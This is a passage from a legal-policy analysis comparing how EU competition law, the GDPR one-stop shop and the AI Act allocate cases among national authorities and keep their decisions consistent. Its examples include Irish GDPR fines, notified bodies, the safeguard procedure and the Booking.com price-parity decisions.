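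Cartel members who confess also keep some control. Under the Network Notice, a leniency application to one authority does not count as an application to any other, so the Commission advised firms to apply to every authority that might be well placed to act, at the same time if necessary. Other authorities may learn through the network that a case exists, but they may not use that information to start an investigation. They generally need the applicant's consent to receive its evidence unless, for example, it has also applied to them or they promise in writing not to use the evidence to punish it.

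A cartel member can therefore influence which authority acts first and which ones see its documents. But leaving an authority out is risky, because that authority can still open a case using information from other sources.

### Data protection follows the headquarters

By contrast, under the one-stop shop of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, the authority in the country of a company's main establishment leads the company's cross-border cases. The main establishment is usually the company's central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides how the company uses personal data. The location of the EU headquarters therefore often determines the lead authority, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. The other authorities can object to a draft decision, and a European board can settle the dispute, but neither runs the investigation.

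A company with one EU headquarters has one lead authority, which it chose by deciding where to put that headquarters. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each national authority can pursue it separately. That gives a foreign developer a reason to open a real European headquarters.

Many technology companies opened their EU headquarters in Ireland, and Amazon chose Luxembourg, which concentrated the largest cases in those two countries. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) counts €7.1 billion in fines across the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom between May 2018 and January 2026.

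| Authority | Fines since May 2018 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | €4.04 billion | 57% |
| Luxembourg | €746.56 million | 11% |
| All others | about €2.3 billion | 33% |

The Irish authority also imposed eight of the ten largest fines. Almost all of Luxembourg's total comes from one €746 million fine against Amazon, which a court there upheld in March 2025. The "others" figure may be too high because DLA Piper could not always separate French GDPR fines from fines under other privacy rules.

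Fines exaggerate the concentration because they rise with a company's size, but complaints show it too. The Independent's *75% of Irish data watchdog’s GDPR decisions since 2018 overruled* cites research by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, which found that 87% of the cross-border complaints to the Irish authority involved the same eight companies, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and Apple. ICCL's earlier *2021 DPA report* (2021) counted 164 cases of Europe-wide significance in which Ireland was the lead authority.

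Ireland seems to dominate large technology cases much more than cross-border cases in general. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* reports 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures across the EU in 2025, of which 572 led to final decisions. Ireland's Data Protection Commission concluded 208 cross-border complaints that year, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The two sources count different things, so the figures do not give an exact Irish share.

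The one-stop shop also takes away most of the complainant's choice of enforcer. A person in Vienna can complain to the Austrian authority about a company based in Dublin, but the Irish authority leads the case. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2023) says that it, in turn, passes on complaints about companies whose lead authority is elsewhere.

### Whether enforcement drew the firms to Ireland

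The concentration would be evidence of forum shopping only if companies had chosen Ireland for its data protection authority. That is unlikely to have been the original reason, because Apple, Google and Facebook were there before the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016. Apple has had operations in Cork since 1980, Google chose Dublin for its European headquarters in 2003 and Facebook followed in 2008. Ireland's 12.5% tax rate on trading profits, English-speaking workforce and growing cluster of technology employers are enough to explain the choice.

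The dates do not completely rule out enforcement as a motive. The 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR already tied the applicable national law to a company's place of establishment, so a legal department could have seen some value in an Irish base before 2016. Companies that had come for the tax rate may also have stayed, or moved more decisions to Dublin, partly because they liked having a single lead authority there. Separating these motives would require internal company records or a change in enforcement while taxes stayed the same. Critics' claims that the Irish authority was lenient would not show that companies moved for that reason, because they could have benefited from leniency without seeking it.

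A company's motive for choosing its headquarters matters less to the design of a law than it seems, because a rule that assigns cases by headquarters will tend to concentrate responsibility wherever headquarters cluster, even if no company thinks about enforcement. In its 2020 review of the GDPR, the Commission noted that the largest technology companies were established in Ireland and Luxembourg, and that the two authorities might therefore need more resources than their populations would suggest (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Ireland, Luxembourg Lag in Support for Policing EU Data Privacy Compliance*, 2020). Tax policy had given these two small countries responsibility for much of Europe's most important data protection work.

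### The AI Act follows the market

Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act has no one-stop shop for the systems that national authorities supervise (Marcelin). A market surveillance authority is responsible for "the territory of the Member State concerned", according to the definition quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 153*. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) likewise describes each national authority as watching its own market.

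Suppose a software firm in Dublin builds a hiring tool on another company's frontier model and sells it to employers in Ireland, Germany and Spain. Once the high-risk duties apply, the Spanish authority can evaluate the tool if it has sufficient reason to think the tool poses a risk. Under Article 79 of the amended act (in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy), the authority can order the firm to correct or withdraw the tool, normally within 15 working days. If the firm does not comply, the authority can take the tool off the Spanish market. It does not need Ireland's permission, and the Irish authority cannot stop it by declaring the tool safe.

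The reporting rules work the same way. If the tool causes a serious incident in Seville, the firm must report it to the Spanish authority, because providers of high-risk systems report to the member state where the incident occurred.

CMS counts around 2,000 market surveillance authorities that will apply the act, an average of more than 70 per member state. A product's purpose determines which of a country's authorities is responsible for it, so a company has some influence over which authority it deals with, although a different purpose can also bring different legal duties.

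The provider's location has little effect on which authority takes a case. A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in a member state of its choice before it sells a high-risk system in the Union. The representative keeps the documents, answers authorities' questions and can receive their orders in the provider's place, but its address does not give the local authority the lead. When the AI Office receives an incident report about a system it supervises, it passes the relevant information to the authority where the provider or its representative is located. It also sends that authority copies of its information requests and warns it of inspections, but the authority has no power to decide the case.

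A provider's location matters more if a testing body loses its official status. Certificates from that body can then stay valid for nine months if another body takes over responsibility and the authority in the provider's home country confirms that the systems pose no risk. The home authority can also extend the period. A provider in a country with an accommodating authority might therefore gain some time, but only for systems that needed a certificate.

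### Choosing who issues the certificate

Those testing bodies, known as notified bodies, are often private companies. Member states designate them to check whether products meet EU requirements. Under Article 43, a provider that needs a certificate for a biometric system "may choose any of the notified bodies". A French company can go to a Czech body, and nothing in the act limits the certificate to the Czech market. By contrast, the emergency exemption in Article 46 lets an authority allow an unchecked system only within its own country. One certificate therefore covers the whole EU market for up to four years, or five for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

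A provider's choice of notified body is the clearest case of forum shopping that the act permits. The provider normally pays the body, which therefore has a commercial reason to avoid a reputation as the strictest in Europe. The act guards against this by requiring notified bodies to be independent of the providers they assess and to tell one another which certificates they have refused or withdrawn, so a provider cannot easily hide a rejection from the next body it tries. The Commission and other member states can object before a body starts work. If a body later proves incompetent and its own government does nothing, the Commission can suspend it.

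National authorities can also act against a certified system. The Spanish authority, for example, can evaluate a system with a Czech certificate and restrict it in Spain. It can even demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the act if the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

Few frontier AI products will need a certificate, because among systems for sensitive uses, only biometric ones require it. Even providers of biometric systems may check their own compliance if they have fully applied the official technical standards. A public authority checks biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the Commission assigns the check to a notified body, and this specific rule probably overrides providers' general right under Article 43 to choose their notified body.

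### What choice does to the error rate

A product that breaks the rules can have a much better chance of reaching the whole market if clearance by any one authority is enough and the company can keep applying. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 27 authorities would wrongly clear the product 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 27 would correctly refuse it is 0.95^27, or about 25%, so the company has about a 75% chance of getting at least one wrong clearance.

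If each authority instead decides only for its own territory, there is still a 75% chance that at least one makes a mistake, but each mistake lets the product into one country rather than 27. On average, the product would enter 27 × 0.05 = 1.35 countries, or 5% of the EU market if all national markets were the same size. The chance of it entering every country would be practically zero.

A single central authority with the same error rate would also expose 5% of the market on average. But it would keep the product out everywhere nineteen times out of twenty, and let it in everywhere the other time.

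The company may instead have to pick one authority whose decision covers the whole EU. If all the authorities are equally careful, its choice makes no difference and the risk of a wrongful clearance is 5%. But suppose 26 authorities wrongly clear the product 4% of the time and one does so 31% of the time, which still averages 5%. A company that knows which authority is lax can choose it and have a 31% chance of reaching the whole market.

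| Rule | Chance of reaching all 27 markets | Average share of the EU market reached |
|---|---|---|
| Any clearance opens the EU, and the company can try all 27 | 75% | 75% |
| Each authority decides for its own territory | Practically zero | 5% |
| One central authority decides for the EU | 5% | 5% |
| The company picks the laxest authority, which decides for the EU | 31% | 31% |

The 75% figure is probably too high for any real system. Authorities often rely on the same documents and tests, so if one misses a flaw, others are likely to miss it too. If they always made the same mistakes, trying all 27 would succeed only 5% of the time. Repeated applications also cost money, and news of a refusal can reach the next assessor. The 31% figure depends on how much the authorities differ and on whether companies can tell how they differ. It involves only one decision, so it does not require the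 authorities' mistakes to be independent.

The certificate rule in the AI Act resembles the last row of the table, with some elements of the first. National market surveillance resembles the second row, except that restrictions can spread. If one authority restricts a system and nobody objects within three months, or 30 days for a prohibited practice, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must restrict the system too. Firms therefore have less to gain from looking for a lenient authority, since it can open only its own market, while a strict one may end up closing all 27. But one mistaken ban could also keep a lawful product out of the whole EU if the other authorities do not check the ban carefully.

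### Where a frontier developer can still choose

Under the AI Act, a developer has almost no way to choose who supervises its model or its own chatbot or agent. The AI Office will do so whether the developer puts its European office in Dublin, Paris or Vilnius. If the developer licensed its model to unrelated firms instead of selling its own products, national authorities would supervise the products. But those firms would answer to the authorities of every country where they sell, so the developer would have exchanged one enforcer for many without choosing any of them.

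Companies that build on somebody else's frontier model have more room to choose their enforcer. One that makes a tool for reading shoppers' emotions from camera images may be able to choose its notified body. It could also look for a favourable regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a national authority supervises the development and testing of a new system. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that member states could run these schemes differently and interpret the act differently within them, which would encourage companies to look for the easiest one. Common guidelines from the Commission would reduce the differences. Even a lenient sandbox would not stop another country's authority from acting once the product was on sale there.

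A frontier developer has the most choice of enforcer in data protection, which falls outside the AI Act. Data protection rules apply to personal data used to train a model, and the one-stop shop still assigns those cases by main establishment. Ireland's Data Protection Commission reports that in 2025 it was the lead authority regulating how large technology firms based there trained generative AI models. That year it also opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' data for AI training. Regulators in Brussels can therefore supervise the safety of a model while those in Dublin supervise the developer's use of personal data to train it. A developer that has not yet set up in Europe can still choose its data protection authority, as long as it is willing to put real decision-making power in the country it picks.

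Developers have much less choice of enforcer in competition cases about frontier AI. If a developer tied its chatbot to a dominant product across Europe, the effects would reach more than three member states, and the Commission would be well placed to act. National authorities could also act unless the Commission opened proceedings first.

Complainants also have some choice under the AI Act. Article 85 lets anyone complain to "the relevant market surveillance authority" but doesn't define which authority is relevant when a system is sold in several countries. If the complaint concerns a system that the AI Office supervises, a national authority with well-founded suspicions can ask the office to assess it. The office must take "utmost account" of the request and say within four months whether it will use its powers, giving reasons if it will not. A consumer group that expects little from complaining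 directly to the office could look for a sympathetic national authority to make that request.

But that authority has to send its request through its country's single point of contact. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming these contact points, the Commission's list had them for only eight of the 27 member states, according to Marcelin.

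## How authorities' decisions are kept consistent

An authority that has a case can still decide it differently from how other national authorities would. To prevent this, competition authorities show the Commission most of their decisions in draft. In data protection, a board of authorities can overrule the authority leading the case. The AI Act lets other authorities object after one of them has taken a product off its national market.

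### A competition case from first notice to judgment

Suppose the Belgian competition authority suspects that a maker of hearing aids punishes shops for discounting online, and that this affects trade with other member states. Under Article 11(3) of Regulation 1/2003, the authority must tell the Commission in writing before, or without delay after, its first formal investigative step, such as a search of the maker's offices. Other national authorities may also see the notice, so a Dutch official with a similar complaint can find out that Belgium is already investigating.

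Months or years later, the authority drafts a decision. Under Article 11(4), it must send the Commission a summary of the case, along with the draft or another document showing what it plans to do, at least 30 days before adopting the decision. The Commission can ask for more of the file and comment on the draft. Its comments do not bind the authority, and other national authorities have no vote.

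The duty to send a draft covers decisions that order a firm to end an infringement, accept commitments or withdraw the benefit of a block exemption (a regulation that exempts a whole category of agreements). An authority that drops a case does not have to send a draft or allow 30 days for comments, but under the Network Notice it should tell the network that it has closed the case.

The duty also does not cover decisions made under national law alone, which make up about half of the national decisions that Steppe and colleagues counted. These decisions can rest on stricter national rules about conduct by a single firm. Eunews (2026) reported in February that the Commission was considering whether to harmonise those rules further or instead expand coordination within the network. The Commission expected to finish assessing the options in the third quarter of 2026, after a public consultation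 that ran from July to October 2025 (European Commission, *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*).

If the Commission cannot persuade the Belgian authority to change its draft, it can take over the case under Article 11(6) by opening proceedings. It must first consult any authority already working on the case. Once the Commission opens proceedings, national authorities lose their competence to apply Articles 101 and 102 to the case. In *Slovak Telekom* (2021), the Court of Justice limited this loss of competence to the same alleged infringement by the same firms, on the same markets and in the same period.

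Once the authorities have settled who has the case, the Commission has said in the Network Notice that it will normally take over only in these situations:

- Authorities plan conflicting decisions in the same case.
- A planned decision obviously conflicts with settled case law.
- An authority is unduly drawing out its proceedings.
- EU competition policy or effective enforcement needs a Commission decision.
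- The authority concerned does not object.

If the Commission has already ruled on the hearing-aid maker's practice, Article 16 prevents national authorities and courts from contradicting that ruling. Courts must also avoid rulings that would conflict with a decision the Commission is contemplating in proceedings it has opened, and they can pause their own case to wait for that decision.

This rule comes from a dispute about ice cream in Ireland. HB, a Unilever company, lent shops free freezers on condition that they stored only HB products in them. The Irish High Court upheld the arrangement in 1992, but the Commission found it unlawful in 1998, while an appeal was pending before the Irish Supreme Court. In *Masterfoods* (2000), the Court of Justice held that the Supreme Court could not contradict the Commission, even though the High Court had ruled first.

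The ban on contradiction applies only to the practice that the Commission examined, so another manufacturer with nearly identical contracts could still get a different result. Under *Gasorba* (2017), a national court can also find an agreement unlawful even if the Commission has accepted commitments about it. The Commission's general guidance binds national authorities even less. In *Expedia* (2012), the Court held that France's authority could pursue an agreement between firms whose market shares were below the threshold in a Commission notice.

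If the hearing-aid maker appeals, the judges can ask the Commission for information or an opinion under Article 15. The Commission can also send written observations on its own initiative if the coherent application of the rules requires it. In 2009 the Court of Justice allowed it to do so even in a Dutch tax dispute about whether a company could deduct part of a competition fine. Observations do not bind the judges, and the Commission can send them only if it hears about the case in time. Member states must send the Commission copies of judgments, but these arrive after the court has ruled, which is too late for observations.

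The Court of Justice gives binding answers to questions of EU law, usually after more than a year, but national competition authorities cannot refer questions to it. In *Syfait* (2005), the Court refused to answer the Greek authority because it did not consider the authority a court, partly since the Commission could take over its cases. An authority unsure what Article 102 means can consult the Commission, but it cannot get a binding answer until someone appeals its decision and a judge decides to refer the question.

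### How often the Commission takes a case away

In its April 2009 review of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission reported that national authorities had sent it more than 300 draft decisions and that it had not taken over any of those cases to keep the law coherent. There has been no well-documented takeover for that purpose since. Steppe and colleagues counted 1,331 prohibition and commitment decisions applying EU law that the authorities of the present member states adopted up to the end of 2022, so even if one takeover has been overlooked, the rate is below one in a thousand.

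The Commission sometimes opens a case that a national authority is already handling. In November 2016, for example, it opened proceedings over the Czech state railway's fares between Prague and Ostrava, almost five years after the Czech authority opened its own. But opening such a case is different from stopping a national decision because it would depart from EU law.

One explanation for the rarity is that the authorities mostly agree. They apply the same case law, and many of their cases are cartels, where the law leaves little to dispute once an authority has proved that firms fixed prices. The Commission's 2024 evaluation, summarised in riskcompliance.biz's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework*, concluded that the rules had generally achieved "effective, efficient and uniform application". That is some evidence of consistency, although the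 Commission was evaluating a system it runs.

Deterrence would produce the same record, because an authority that receives critical comments can change its draft within the 30 days, and outsiders will see only the final decision. Even the firm under investigation usually cannot tell whether this happened, because its right to see the file does not cover correspondence between the Commission and national authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains a similar exclusion for AI cases, so the same uncertainty is likely to arise there.

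The Commission also has good reasons to be reluctant, and a moderate disagreement rarely justifies intervening. Because it cannot veto a draft decision, it has to open its own case instead. It has about a month to choose whether to do so, and its cases take more than four years on average to decide. It would also be overriding an authority whose help it may soon need with an inspection.

Reluctance to take over cases probably matters most when a business practice is new. A draft cannot obviously conflict with settled case law where none exists, so two authorities can reach different but defensible conclusions without meeting that condition for a takeover. In the hotel-booking cases, authorities treated similar contract terms differently, which is hard to explain if they all agreed or feared a takeover. The rarity of takeovers is therefore decent evidence that authorities seldom defy clear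 EU law, but weak evidence that they agree on new questions, which are mostly what frontier AI raises.

The Commission may also be right not to use its power to take cases away from national authorities. *The Constitutional Limits of EU Competition Law* challenges the common assumption that uniformity is desirable, arguing that the EU treaties sometimes leave room for different choices. On that view, the Commission respects the division of powers by sometimes leaving cases with national authorities. The argument is harder to apply to a technical safety requirement, where a difference between two countries is more likely to mean that one of them made a mistake.

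### Double punishment

If several authorities can act, a firm may face two penalties for the same conduct. Once a decision is final, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits trying or punishing someone again for the same offence. This principle, *ne bis in idem*, also covers competition fines. The Court of Justice explained how it works in two judgments on 22 March 2022.

In the first case, Belgium's postal regulator fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million in 2011 over a discount scheme that it considered discriminatory. In 2012 the Belgian competition authority fined bpost about €37.4 million for the same scheme, as an abuse of dominance. A court later found no discrimination and annulled the regulator's fine.

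Under the Court's *bpost* judgment, a firm's protection against a second set of proceedings depends on whether the facts are the same, even if the two authorities apply different laws. A second set can still be lawful, but only if the two laws pursue different legitimate aims, clear rules allow the firm to foresee both proceedings, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalties fit the seriousness of the offence.

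In *Nordzucker*, two authorities applied the same law. Germany's authority fined sugar producers in 2014 for dividing up markets. Its decision mentioned a 2006 telephone call in which a manager at Südzucker complained to Nordzucker about sugar deliveries into Austria. Austria's authority then brought its own case, relying on the same call.

Both authorities were applying the EU ban on cartels, so different aims could not justify a second case. The Court held that Austria could proceed only if the German decision had not dealt with the cartel's effects in Austria, and it left the Austrian court to check this. Two authorities can therefore punish the same cartel if each limits its decision to its own territory. The rule prevents them from punishing the same effects twice, but it does not make them use the same standard or set similar fines.

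By the same reasoning, Spain and Germany could probably each fine a software firm for one defective hiring tool, if each fine covered only that country's market. A frontier developer is more likely to face a situation like *bpost*, with separate penalties under the AI Act and another law. For platform systems, the preamble to the 2026 amendment states that authorities should take account of final penalties for the same conduct under other rules, so that the total remains proportionate.

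### A board that can overrule the lead authority

Under the GDPR, the lead authority must send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If the lead authority accepts an objection, it sends a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond.

If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board under Article 65 of the GDPR. The board brings together the national authorities and the EU's own data protection supervisor. It has one month, or two in a complex case, to adopt a binding decision by a two-thirds majority. If it misses that deadline, it has another two weeks to decide by simple majority. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the board's.

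The WhatsApp case shows how much this process can change a decision. In December 2018 Ireland's Data Protection Commission began investigating whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough how it used their data. Two years later it sent the other authorities a draft decision proposing a fine of €30–50 million. Eight of them objected. The board ruled in July 2021, and the Irish authority then raised the fine to €225 million in its final decision.

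The board disagreed with the Irish authority on several points of law. It held that the turnover of the whole Facebook group mattered when setting the fine, not only when calculating the legal maximum. It also added infringements, including a breach of the general principle of transparency, which accounted for €90 million of the final fine. WhatsApp got three months to comply instead of the six in the draft.

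Under competition law's procedure, the eight authorities could have commented on the draft, but the Irish authority could have adopted it anyway unless the Commission took over the case. The GDPR gave them a way to prevail without restarting the investigation. The process was also fairly quick, with the final decision coming about eight months after the draft, which had taken the Irish authority two years to produce.

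A binding decision by a board makes it harder to know whom to sue. WhatsApp challenged the board's decision in the EU's General Court, which rejected the case as inadmissible in December 2022, reasoning that only the Irish decision directly affected the company. In February 2026 the Court of Justice reversed that ruling and sent the case back, so companies can contest the board's decision directly. This improves their legal protection but allows litigation over one fine to continue in both Dublin and Luxembourg.

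Article 65 is weak when a lead authority investigates too little, because the other authorities cannot object until they have a draft. The General Court reduced this problem in January 2025 when it ruled, against the Irish authority, that the board could order the authority to investigate Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp further and produce new drafts.

An urgent procedure also covers cases without a draft decision. In July 2023 Norway's authority temporarily banned Meta from some behavioural advertising in Norway, then asked the board for a decision covering the whole European Economic Area. In October the board told the Irish authority to impose a wider ban within two weeks.

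The EU adopted a procedural regulation in November 2025 to deal with ordinary delays. From April 2027, an authority will normally have 15 months to investigate a cross-border case and submit a draft decision. Complex cases can take up to 12 months more. The authority will also have to share a summary of the main issues early, while other authorities can still influence what it investigates. Under the normal timetable, the WhatsApp draft would have been due about nine months before it was submitted.

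### An AI case under the safeguard procedure

The AI Act takes its procedure for settling disputes from product safety law. Suppose that in March 2028 the Spanish market surveillance authority finds that a Dublin firm's hiring tool, which runs on another company's frontier model, marks down applicants over fifty. The authority orders the firm to fix the tool within 15 working days.

If the firm obeys, it must also fix the tool everywhere else in the EU. If the problem extends beyond Spain, the Spanish authority tells the Commission and the other member states what it found. The formal procedure for objections starts only if the firm does not take adequate action and an authority then restricts the system. One authority's interpretation could therefore change a product in 27 countries without any review by the others, unless the firm resists or goes to court.

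If the firm refuses, the Spanish authority takes the tool off the Spanish market and notifies the Commission and the other member states. Under Article 79 of the amended act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, the authority must describe the alleged breach, the risk, the measures taken and the firm's arguments in its notice. It must also say whether the problem involves a prohibited practice, the high-risk requirements, the transparency rules or a flaw in an official technical standard.

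The other authorities and the Commission have three months from the original notice to object. If the Irish authority objects, the Commission consults the Spanish authority and the firm, and must decide within six months of the same notice whether the restriction was justified. For prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation, the limits are 30 and 60 days. An objection on the last day therefore leaves the Commission only about three months to decide, or 30 days if the case involves a prohibited practice.

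If the Commission finds the measure justified, every member state must restrict the tool. If not, Spain must lift its restriction. Until the Commission decides, the tool can be off the market in Spain and on sale in Germany. This divergence can last up to six months, or longer if the Commission misses its deadline, and Article 81 sets no consequence for a late decision. The divergence is reasonable because it lets authorities act quickly against a dangerous product. A 30-day wait before every restriction, as in competition law, would leave people exposed in the meantime.

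If a national authority restricts a high-risk system that complies with the act but still endangers people, the Commission reviews the measure even without an objection. Article 82 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. This review is important for frontier models because their abilities may create risks that the requirements do not cover, and because authorities have the most room to disagree about what counts as a danger from these models.

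The safeguard procedure does not cover fines. Spain and Germany could both correctly conclude that the hiring tool broke the law and then fine the firm very different amounts. Other authorities would have no draft to comment on and no board to take their objections to.

### Requests to the AI Office and warnings from it

National authorities cannot act against a frontier developer as the provider of its own chatbot. Under Article 75(2a), they can ask the AI Office to act, and it must tell them within four months whether it will. The request must name the company, describe the facts and the suspected breach, and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion.

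The four-month deadline applies only to that answer. If the office opens an investigation, it must report major developments to the national contact point, but it has no deadline for finishing. If it declines, the amendment gives the national authority no procedure for overriding that decision. An Italian authority that believes a chatbot is harming teenagers in Italy could be refused after four months and have no power under the AI Act to act against the provider.

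Two other routes have no deadline for an answer. Under Article 75a(2), an authority that has only "reason to suspect" a breach can ask the office to assess the matter. Under Article 88(2), an authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model if that is necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its own work. An authority with a suspicion but little evidence may therefore wait longer than four months, and outsiders find it hardest to gather evidence about frontier developers' products.

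In turn, the AI Office must notify a country's market surveillance authority before prohibiting, restricting, withdrawing or recalling a system on that country's market, under Article 75(1d). For a chatbot on sale throughout the EU, it must notify an authority in each of the 27 countries. This gives hospitals, schools and public bodies that rely on the product a chance to prepare, if their national authority passes on the notice. But the act sets no minimum notice period, and the AI Office has to consult national authorities only "where appropriate".

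National competition authorities have a stronger position when the Commission plans a decision. Under Article 14 of Regulation 1/2003, it must consult a committee of their representatives and send them a preliminary draft. The Commission must take the "utmost account" of the committee's opinion but is not bound by it. The consultation lets 27 national officials read the draft and raise objections before the decision reaches the firm.

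### The AI Board can only advise

The European Artificial Intelligence Board has much less power than the data protection board. The AI board has one representative from each member state, one of whom is the chair. The AI Office attends without a vote, prepares the agenda and provides the secretariat. Under Article 66, the AI board can issue opinions and recommendations, share expertise, help authorities align their practices and support joint investigations. It cannot settle disputes between authorities or order an authority to act.

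The board has some influence over how the Commission supervises models. The AI Office must consult the board before evaluating a general-purpose model and must inform it of measures that follow an alert from the independent scientific panel, but neither duty gives the board a veto.

Advice can still make enforcement more consistent if the people who give it also apply the law in their own countries. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, draw on research about officials who work in a national administration while taking part in EU networks. They expect closer ties between EU and national bodies, and more uniform practice, where governments have moved tasks from ministries to specialised agencies. But member states choose their own representatives on the AI Board, and someone from a ministry may know little about how the country's dozens of market surveillance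 authorities handle cases.

Shared guidance may do more than the board to keep ordinary cases consistent. The Commission must issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements, and a system that meets the official technical standards is presumed to comply. In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the European Union links timely guidance and standards to a lower risk of "divergent interpretation and uneven application". The high-risk duties were postponed to December 2027 partly because the guidance and standards were late. Standards help less when a frontier model has abilities that the people who wrote them did not foresee.

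### What national AI authorities lack

The table compares the rules for cases that national authorities handle. For the AI Act, it leaves out systems that only the AI Office supervises.

| | Competition law | Data protection | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to inform | By the first formal investigative step | Lead authority shares relevant information and its draft | After finding a breach that extends beyond the country, or after restricting a system |
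| Prior review of drafts | Commission can comment on prohibitions and commitments | Other authorities concerned can object | None |
| Binding settlement | No vote among authorities; Commission must take over the case | Board decides and the lead authority must follow | Commission decides whether a restriction was justified |
| Takeover | Yes, under Article 11(6) | No, but the board can give binding instructions | No |
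| Deadline | Draft due 30 days before adoption | Four weeks to object; usually one or two months for the board | Three months to object and six for a decision; 30 and 60 days for prohibited practices |

The lack of early notice to the Commission may matter more than the Commission's lack of power to take over cases. Two AI authorities can investigate the same hiring tool for a year without knowing about each other's investigation, and one can settle on a strict interpretation before the other has formed a view. By the time the safeguard procedure starts, the first authority has publicly accused a company of breaking the law, which makes it harder for the authority to back down. In competition law, both authorities would have told the Commission when their investigations began.

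For a product sold in several countries, the safeguard procedure largely makes up for the missing takeover power, because one authority that acts can overcome the inaction of the other 26. Suppose the Irish authority ignores the Dublin firm's hiring tool, or investigates and wrongly finds no problem. Neither triggers the procedure. But if Spain restricts the tool, the Irish authority must either object, in which case the Commission decides, or accept the measure and restrict the tool in Ireland too.

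The procedure may fail if each authority waits for another to act. Suppose that testing a complicated tool costs €500,000 and that stopping the tool would prevent €100,000 of harm in each member state. The total benefit across the 27 states is €2.7 million, but an authority that pays for the test alone spends €500,000 to prevent €100,000 of harm to its own residents. Article 74(11) allows authorities and the Commission to propose joint investigations of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two countries. Authorities could then share the cost, but none has to join.

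A case confined to one country is harder still. An Irish employer might ignore the hiring tool's instructions and let it reject applicants without any human check. If the Irish authority does nothing, the Spanish authority has nothing to restrict, because the fault lies in how the employer uses the tool. The Commission could take over a competition case if a national authority were unduly drawing out its investigation, but it cannot take over this one. It could sue Ireland for failing to enforce EU law, but that takes years. The applicants can complain to the Irish authority or go to an Irish court, where the outcome is uncertain.

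## Where competition authorities still decided differently

A good test of the network's consistency would be for several authorities to judge the same contract term, used by one company across Europe, under the same article at about the same time. The investigations of the hotel-booking platform Booking.com came close to that, and the authorities disagreed.

### What price-parity clauses do

Booking.com lists hotel rooms and takes a commission on each booking. Its contracts contained price-parity clauses, which limit how cheaply a hotel may sell the same room elsewhere. A "wide" clause forbids a lower price on any other sales channel. A "narrow" clause lets the hotel charge less on rival platforms or over the phone, but not on its own website.

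Suppose a room costs €100 on a platform that takes a 20% commission, so the hotel keeps €80. A new platform takes only 10%. The hotel could list the room there for €90 and keep €81, so both it and the guest would be better off. A wide clause forbids this, so the new platform gains little by charging hotels less. A narrow clause allows it, but the hotel's own website must still show at least €100 and will look expensive next to the new platform. Many hotels prefer to keep one price everywhere, so some authorities suspected that narrow clauses preserve much of the harm that wide ones cause.

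The platforms' main defence was the risk of free-riding. If hotels can undercut a platform on their own websites, travellers may find a hotel on the platform and then book directly, and the platform earns nothing for its work.

### Three authorities accept the clause and one bans it

In April 2015 the French, Italian and Swedish authorities accepted Booking.com's commitment to replace its wide clause with a narrow one, according to the EU competition authorities' *Report on the monitoring exercise*. Booking.com made the change throughout the EU in July, and its rival Expedia did the same in August. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had banned the wide clause used by HRS, a large German platform, in 2013. In December 2015 it banned Booking.com's narrow clause too.

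Parliaments added further differences. In August 2015, four months after the French authority had accepted narrow clauses, a French law made all price-parity clauses void. By the end of 2016 the rules for Booking.com looked like this:

| Country | Price-parity clause allowed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | None | Decision of the competition authority |
| France, Austria | None | National legislation |
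| Italy, Sweden, Ireland | Narrow | Commitments to the competition authority |
| Most other member states | Narrow | Booking.com's own EU-wide policy |

A hotel in Munich could therefore advertise a cheaper room on its own website than on Booking.com, while a hotel in Milan could not. Different market conditions can justify different outcomes, and Germany did have a strong local platform in HRS. But the authorities mainly disagreed about whether a booking platform needs a narrow clause to protect itself from free-riding, and it is hard to see why the answer would differ between Germany and Italy.

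The network's procedures entitled the Commission to see drafts of all these authorities' decisions, and it did not take over any of the cases.

### What the authorities learned from the split

In 2016 ten national authorities and the Commission tried to measure the effects of the changes. They sent a questionnaire to 16,000 hotels, of which 1,600 replied, and collected room prices from travel websites.

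The price data suggested that the changes had some effect. After the switch to narrow clauses, hotels in eight of the ten countries varied their prices more between platforms. Price differences also grew in France after the switch and the new law, and in Germany after the ban on Booking.com's narrow clause.

The survey results were less encouraging. Of the hotels surveyed, 47% did not know that Booking.com and Expedia had changed their clauses, and 79% said they had not charged different prices on different platforms since the change. Nine in ten reported no change in the basic commission they paid. Authorities had hoped that hotels would push commissions down by offering lower room prices on platforms that charged less commission, but only 3% of hotels said they had done so.

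These results could not settle which approach was better. The German ban had been in effect for only a few months, Expedia still used a narrow clause in Germany, and smaller platforms still used wide clauses elsewhere. The price data also did not always show whether a lower price was for the same product or a different one, such as a room without breakfast. The consultancy Oxera noted in *Parity agreements and theories of harm in the hotel booking sector* (2017) that the findings were less conclusive than some economists and lawyers had expected.

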